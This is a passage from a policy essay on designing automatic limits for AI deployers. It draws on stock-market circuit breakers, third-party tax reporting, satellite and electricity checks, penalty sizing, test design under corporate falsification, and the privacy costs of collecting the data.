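Stock exchanges have the most fully automatic limits of the four cases. Under the American thresholds in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, the market closes for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

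China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. The market closed early on the first trading day and again on the fourth, after less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. It said the rule was not the main cause of the fall in prices but had produced a "magnet effect", in which traders sell faster as a halt approaches because they fear being locked in.

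| Market and date | First halt | Next threshold | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 27 October 1997 | 350 points (4.5 per cent) | 550 points (7.1 per cent), market closes | Reached it in about 25 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5 per cent | 7 per cent, market closes | Reached it in about 6 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5 per cent | 7 per cent, market closes | Reached it in about 2 minutes |
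| New York, 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 | 7 per cent | 13 per cent, second halt | Never reached it |

Research on the magnet effect is divided. Subrahmanyam predicted it in a 1994 model. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that traders in New York sped up their trading before the 1997 halt, and Wong, Kong and Li (2020) found a magnet effect in the Chinese data. But a working group set up by the American exchanges studied the four halts of March 2020, found no significant magnet effect and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it. Still, the market did not fall to the next threshold on any of the four days, including one that it ended 12 per cent down.

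The gaps between thresholds in the table may partly explain the difference. In 1997 and in China, less than 3 percentage points separated the first halt from the closure of the market, so anyone who wanted to sell had to do so as soon as trading resumed. In 2020 the gap was 6 points, and the next threshold brought only another short pause. China's first threshold was also too close to ordinary movements, since its main share index had repeatedly fallen by 5 per cent in a day during 2015. The narrow gap is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chinese investors were also worried about a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

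The American circuit breaker is the best example here of a triggered limit that worked. It uses a public index that no single trader can easily move by 7 per cent, the index rarely reaches the thresholds, and everyone knows when a halt will end. The circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose for networks of AI agents could share most of these features. A throttle on a large deployer would be harder to design this way, because it might last for months and depend on figures from the company it restricts.

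### When the rush moves the indicator

Investors who rushed to get out before a limit applied also pushed the indicator towards the trigger. Their withdrawals reduced a fund's liquid assets, and their sales lowered the share index. Inference volume would move towards its trigger in the same way, because customers who expected a cap would use more before it took effect.

The rush would lead to more rushing, as spending cuts in a slump lead to further cuts. If every 100 units of extra use led worried customers to bring forward another 40, an initial rise of 100 units would grow to about 167. If every 100 units led them to bring forward another 100 or more, even a small rise could grow until it set off the trigger.

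Basing the trigger on unemployment or a capability score would break this loop, because a week of hurried use barely changes either. Customers might still rush, but that would not bring the limit closer. Keeping the threshold secret would make a rush harder to time, but customers could not plan for the limit and outsiders could not check that officials had applied it. Making each step small is a better remedy. Investors rushed to withdraw because they feared losing all access to their money for ten days. A customer who expects a 2 per cent cut in its allowance has little to gain by rushing.

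## Making indicators costly to falsify

Most of the income on tax returns is reported accurately, even though many taxpayers would like to understate theirs. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) provides some of the best evidence on why, from a field experiment with more than 40,000 Danish tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

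The audits found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that an employer, a bank or another third party had also reported to the tax authority. Audits and letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income but made no difference to the rest, where there was almost nothing to correct. Most Danes who reported honestly seem to have had little opportunity to evade.

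The pattern is the same in the United States. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), taxpayers misreport 1 per cent of income when the payer reports it and deducts tax, as employers do with wages. They misreport 6 per cent when the payer reports the income but deducts nothing, and 55 per cent when there is little or no outside reporting, as with many sole traders. Income in this last group accounts for $179 billion of the projected $696 billion in tax that Americans failed to pay on time.

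These percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumes that behaviour has not changed since. They are the latest available because the update due in autumn 2025 is late (Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). They also probably overstate the effect of outside reporting itself, since people who want to cheat may choose work that pays in cash.

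An employer is a good source of wage data partly because its interests differ from the employee's. Wages are a business expense that lowers the employer's tax bill, so it gains by reporting them in full. A deployer that reports its own inference volume is more like a sole trader reporting their own income, because the figure doesn't come from a party with different interests.

### Who could report on a deployer

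Third-party reporting means getting data on a company from someone else who already holds it. Four kinds of business hold useful records on deployers.

| Possible reporter | What it already records | What its records miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Chip hours rented, by type of chip | Whether the chips served customers or did research |
| Electricity supplier | Energy delivered to each site | What the chips were doing; power generated on site |
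| Payment firm | Card payments from customers | Bank transfers, free use and the deployer's own use |
| Large customer | Its own purchases of AI | Everyone else's use |

Checking a deployer's reports against outside totals, such as cloud bills, works well for catching omitted usage but poorly for catching mislabeled usage. Suppose a deployer reports 700,000 chip hours of customer work and 200,000 of research in a month, but its cloud provider billed it for 1 million. A computer can flag the missing 100,000 hours even if no one suspects the deployer. But if the deployer had falsely reported those hours as research, the totals would match.

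Large customers can help check labels, and they resemble employers most closely. A bank that spends $50 million on AI deducts the cost from its taxable profit, so it has no reason to understate the amount. If the deployer has recorded the bank's account as free testing, its books will not match the bank's. A regulator could ask only customers above some size for these figures, because a small shop's AI bill would be of little use.

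Cloud providers have more mixed interests. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so a limit on either deployer could reduce both the provider's sales and the value of its investment. A provider should therefore face the same penalty for a false report as the deployer. A large omission is also risky because the provider reports its sales to its shareholders.

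Providers would also need to know who their customers really are. Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for controlling large training runs includes identity checks on buyers of computing power, similar to those that banks make. The same checks would make it harder for a deployer to get around a throttle by renting chips through several companies that appear unrelated.

### Deployers that own their data centres

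A deployer that owns its chips and buildings has no cloud provider to report on it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes one such site in Nebraska, where Google owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips are equivalent to 199,000 Nvidia H100s and that they and their supporting equipment need 237 megawatts. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative".

The electricity supplier can still report on such a site. Its meter is accurate because the supplier uses it for billing, and chips doing heavy work draw much more power than idle ones. If a deployer's reported activity accounts for only 70 per cent of a site's electricity, an auditor has a good reason to visit. Some data centres generate their own power from gas, so the gas supplier would have to report on those instead.

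Chip sales provide another check. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry that would track advanced chips from the factory to their owners. If a company designs its own chips, as Google does, the factory that makes them would have to report how many it delivered. The registry would show how much computing the company could do, and its electricity use would show roughly how much it did, but neither would separate customer use from research.

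### What outsiders can see from above

Some checks need no cooperation from the deployer or its suppliers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates a data centre's capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. Computing equipment turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the cooling machinery usually stands outdoors. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

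Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI thinks 80 per cent of its figures for computing power demand are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It adjusted its cooling model to fit some of the same data it used to measure the errors, so the real accuracy may be lower. Six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building for the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI at first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

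If a deployer hides a fifth of its use, the true figure is 1.25 times the reported one. That gap is within the usual margin of error for a single site. Adding up sites helps, since some of the errors cancel. With ten sites of equal size and independent errors, the estimated total would be within a factor of about 1.11 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. However, the errors aren't fully independent, because the same model produces many of the estimates.

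A bigger problem is that satellite images show a data centre's capacity rather than how much it is used. A deployer can double its customers' use of a half-empty data centre without adding any cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that the images can't show the chips indoors, but finds them useful for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. Its two case studies, of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, found mismatches between companies' announcements and what was visible on the ground.

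Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. Epoch estimates that it included 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79. It can miss sites below 100 megawatts, and it often doesn't show which company uses a site that several could rent. These estimates are good enough for deciding where to send an auditor, but much too rough for tightening a legal limit automatically.

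Meters inside the chips could in principle be far more precise. AI chips already record how busy they are, which helps engineers find faults, but the owner controls the software that reads and reports these records. A regulator would need a meter that the owner could not alter and that signed each reading so that nobody could change it afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that proposals to change hardware are the least ready of the tools they discuss. There is no field data from which to estimate an error rate. Such a meter would also count operations without showing whom they served.

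### How large a penalty has to be

Falsifying an indicator pays unless the total loss from being caught exceeds the gain divided by the chance of detection. Suppose a deployer would gain $200 million by hiding enough use to keep a limit from tightening, and the chance of detection is 20 per cent. The loss would have to exceed $1 billion ($200 million ÷ 0.2), including any of the gain the company has to give back.

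New York's RAISE Act falls far short of this. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply to large developers that make certain false statements, fail to report an incident or break their own safety frameworks. If the state detects 20 per cent of violations, a $1 million penalty deters only cheating worth less than $200,000. Even if the state caught every offender, that penalty would not deter a company with $200 million at stake.

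The legislature originally set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million and cut them this year (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The old limits would also have been too low for a throttle. If a court counted each of 12 false monthly reports as a separate violation, the penalties under the current law could total $34 million. The RAISE Act requires disclosure but doesn't limit deployment, so a false report currently gains a company much less than $200 million. Lawmakers who attached a throttle to the same reports would have to change the penalties too.

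Penalties based on revenue grow with the company. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. For a company that earns $1 billion a week, the maximum would be $1.56 billion. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, that would deter falsification that gains the company up to $312 million, which is not enough to protect the ten-week throttle in the earlier example. If avoiding that limit were worth the full $2 billion in revenue, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion.

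Courts and regulators may hesitate to impose fines that large, so raising the chance of detection is often the better approach. If checking reports against cloud and customer records raised it from 20 to 80 per cent, the necessary penalty would fall from $1 billion to $250 million. More inspectors also help. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But audits can miss false reports. If auditors catch half of the false reports they examine, they have to examine 40 per cent of all reports to achieve 20 per cent detection.

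The calculation treats a company as a single decision-maker that weighs risks only in terms of money. Executives who could go to prison for misleading investors will be more cautious than it implies. But they may also be overconfident that they won't be caught, which would make them less cautious.

### Setting a pass mark when companies can cheat

A regulator can also account for cheating when it chooses a threshold. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models a regulator that wants to approve products whose true quality is above a standard and reject the rest. The company being tested can secretly make its product look better, but larger falsifications cost more. One of the paper's examples is software like Volkswagen's, which cheated on emissions tests.

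Their main result is that the pass mark should be higher than the true standard. The standard for Mehta's robustness score for AI models was 0.75. Suppose approval is worth $200 million to a developer, and faking each extra 0.01 costs $20 million. No developer will fake more than 0.10, because the cost would exceed the reward. But if the pass mark is 0.75, a developer whose model really scores 0.66 can fake the missing 0.09 for $180 million and win approval.

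If the regulator raises the pass mark to 0.85, the developer of a model at 0.74 would have to spend $220 million to fake a pass, so it gives up. The developer of a model at 0.75 can just afford to reach the mark, and one with a model at 0.80 can do so for $100 million. Every model that meets the true standard then passes, and no others do. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification", because cheating by the safe developers makes the test accurate.

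This is an awkward basis for a law. Of two developers with models at 0.80, the scrupulous one would fail and the less scrupulous one would pass. The higher mark is easier to defend if developers can also reach it by improving their models. The theory leaves out that possibility because it treats a product's true quality as fixed. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) allows for real improvement at a cost, in a setting where the tester checks several attributes.

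The problem is worse when falsification is cheap. If faking each 0.01 of the score cost only $5 million, developers could afford to fake 0.40, and the pass mark would have to be 1.15, but the scale ends at 1. The best the regulator can do is set the mark at 1 and approve some failing models at random. The developer of a model at 0.70 could fake the missing 0.30 for $150 million and gain $50 million overall. If the regulator gives that model a one-in-four chance of approval without any faking, the chance is also worth $50 million, so the developer has no reason to cheat.

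Approving a dangerous model a quarter of the time is better than approving it every time, but no legislature would release dangerous models at random. A well-chosen pass mark can't make up for falsification that costs almost nothing, so the regulator has to make cheating more expensive or learn to detect it.

Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when faking takes little money or effort, and that when faking takes none, detection is the only way to get useful information. Detection works best with more than two grades, because the regulator can then mark a result down in proportion to the falsification. For instance, if a surprise retest on the version customers use scores 0.05 lower, the regulator could lower the model's grade without failing it.

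The same reasoning applies roughly to a cap on use. If lawmakers want a limit at 100 units and think any deployer can afford to hide a tenth of its use, they could set the threshold at 90. This is harsh on honest deployers, and it favours deployers that own their data centres over those that rent, because owners can hide more. Before setting a threshold this way, lawmakers should get comparable outside data on both groups.

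### Harder targets

A rule can require more than one indicator to cross its threshold before a limit takes effect. Suppose three independent indicators each have a 5 per cent chance of crossing falsely in a given month and an 80 per cent chance of crossing during a real surge. If any two must cross, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.7 per cent and the chance of catching the surge rises to about 90 per cent. A deployer that wanted to avoid triggering the limit would usually have to falsify two sets of figures at once.

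The improvement depends on the indicators being independent. Token counts and revenue from the same company's billing system are nearly the same indicator reported twice. Token counts, electricity and customers' purchases would be better, because a different party holds each record. This requires more reporting and adds delay, since the rule has to wait for the second-slowest figure.

Keeping test questions secret makes capability scores harder to game, although replacing one test with another can change the scores even when capability hasn't changed. Secrecy also prevents developers from checking results they think are wrong, and each use of a test risks leaking it. An independent body that holds the questions and publishes retired ones would reduce both of these problems, but it would have to keep writing new questions.

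Mehta argues that companies find it harder to time releases around thresholds that change with the industry's progress. A threshold can also be partly random. Suppose a limit that would cost a deployer $200 million applies above 100 units of use, and the deployer's true figure is 102. Hiding 2 units saves it the full $200 million. If the regulator instead draws the threshold at random from between 90 and 110, hiding 2 units lowers the chance of the limit applying from 60 to 50 per cent, an expected saving of $20 million.

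But the lottery gives more companies a reason to cheat. A deployer at 95 units had no reason to cheat under the fixed threshold and now faces a 25 per cent chance of a limit. It could even be limited in a year when a deployer at 105 would not have been. Courts may not accept treating companies differently because of a draw.

A graded limit gives almost the same protection without a random draw. Suppose the cap falls by 1 per cent for each unit of use between 90 and 110, and the full 20 per cent cut would cost $200 million. Hiding 2 units then saves $20 million, the same as under the lottery, but everyone can calculate the limit in advance. Random thresholds therefore make sense mainly for actions that can't vary by degree, such as withdrawing a model.

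An unpredictable threshold also conflicts with the purpose of an automatic rule, which has to bind the government as well as the companies. If only officials know the threshold, they can pick it after seeing the figures and claim they had set it in advance. To avoid suspicion of this, they could publish the range of possible thresholds and the method for choosing one, draw the threshold in front of witnesses, and leave it sealed with a court until the measurement period ends.

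A better compromise is to fix the chance of an inspection and randomise who gets one. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who tests a worker on probation when a bad worker can pay to imitate a good one. The employer chooses how intensively to test, but the results arrive at random times. Very informative tests can backfire by giving the bad worker more reason to fake. An employer who can't commit to a testing plan usually tests less and less as probation goes on, while one who can commit keeps the test constant, even when almost certain what kind of worker it has.

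The model is not about AI, so applying it to a deployer is a loose analogy. It still supports a law that requires auditors to check, say, one in five monthly reports, chosen at random, and forbids them to check less often when a company has a clean record. A regulator that trusts a long-standing deployer will be tempted to inspect it less. The deployer would know this and could behave well until inspections became rare.

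Rewards for whistleblowers raise the chance of detection without more inspectors. If a law paid informants 10 to 30 per cent of penalties, as the SEC does, a $1 billion penalty would bring an informant at least $100 million. The RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation would bring at most $300,000, which is little to an engineer whose shares may be worth millions. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. Large rewards also attract weak or malicious tips, so the regulator needs staff to sort them and a secure way to receive confidential files.

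### What bank rules add

Banks have a long record of gaming a formula similar to Mehta's compute-at-risk. Their capital requirements depend on risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. Large banks may calculate this total with their own models, and some chose assumptions that made their loans look safer. The final Basel III reforms require the total to be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard formula. (Mehta describes this as a cap, but it is a minimum.) If a bank's model gives $60 billion and the standard formula gives $100 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion.

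Mehta proposes three similar measures for AI. Evaluators would use standard tables to score a model's autonomy and reach, so that any trained person would get the same result, and that result would act as a floor. Each laboratory would publish both its own figure and the standard one. Outside auditors would have the right to check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting.

Publishing both figures is the easiest of the three, and it would be useful even without a throttle. A laboratory whose own figures were always half the standard ones would have to explain why. A gap wouldn't prove cheating, because a standard table can't cover every real safeguard. The tables would also need frequent revision as developers found new ways to connect models to other systems, and each revision would give companies another chance to lobby.

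Copying the 72.5 per cent floor would be a mistake. Suppose the standard tables put Model X, the imaginary research agent from Mehta's example, at its upper estimate of about 6.4 × 10²⁵, while its developer calculated 3.15 × 10²⁵. The floor would raise the developer's figure to about 4.6 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X would still fall below it.

A bank's capital requirement rises smoothly, so a discount of up to 27.5 per cent only reduces it somewhat. With a threshold, the same discount can determine whether any strict controls apply. Model X would stay in the top tier only if the floor were at least 78.4 per cent. It would be simpler to let the standard figure alone determine the tier and allow a developer to argue for an exception afterwards, as the EU's AI Act does for training compute.

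### What else a government could do with the data

Every defence that relies on collecting more data gives someone a more detailed picture of who uses AI and how. Chip hours and electricity bills reveal little about individuals, but customer records are more sensitive. A list of the law firms, newspapers and political campaigns that buy a particular model could interest officials for reasons unrelated to safety.

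Mehta's proposal is unusual in treating the regulator as a possible threat. The regulator could use safety reports to watch companies' capabilities, press companies to cooperate with intelligence services, demand hidden access to their systems, or punish those out of political favour. A hostile government could inherit, unchanged, a system that companies had joined voluntarily under an earlier one. The June order against two of Anthropic's models makes this worry more than theoretical.

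Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on what officials may use the data for, penalties for breaking them, court review, and an oversight board that includes companies and civil society. The reports would leave out model weights, user data and commercially sensitive details. Tax law offers a partial precedent. American officials can go to prison for disclosing a tax return without authority, and this has protected most returns for decades. But in April 2025 the Treasury agreed to let immigration authorities request taxpayers' addresses, a use few people had in mind when they filed.

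Matching works best when the regulator can see individual transactions, so it conflicts with collecting less data. A reasonable compromise is to have each cloud provider send one monthly total per deployer, and each large customer send one total per supplier. Auditors would see names and contracts only for a random sample, or after the totals failed to match, and would not keep copies. This would make false labels somewhat harder to catch but avoid creating a central file on everyone's use of AI.

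Trade secrets are harder to protect in an industry with so few companies. If two deployers accounted for all measured use, each could subtract its own figure from a published total and learn the other's. With three, each would learn the combined total of its two rivals. Statistical agencies often withhold figures that reveal too much about a single company. A throttle's indicator can't stay secret, though, because outsiders need it to check that the government applied the rule. The total could be published as an index after a short delay, with the underlying figures open to independent auditors. This would hide absolute volumes but not changes in them.

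Sharing data between governments would improve matching but also increase the number of places it could leak from. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could use an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange confidential AI reports. A shared secure channel is safer than emailing documents, but each state that joins adds its own staff, politics and disclosure laws.

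Mehta also wants the whole system to expire unless the legislature renews it, so that a new government can't inherit it automatically. But if the power to collect data expired while a throttle was in force, the indicator would disappear, and nobody could tell whether the release condition had been met. The law would have to specify whether the limit then stays, leaving officials with a restriction that no figure could lift, or ends, which would give deployers a strong reason to lobby against renewal. Setting the expiry date for a fixed period after the last limit ends would avoid both problems, but a limit that lasted for years would also extend the government's access to the data.
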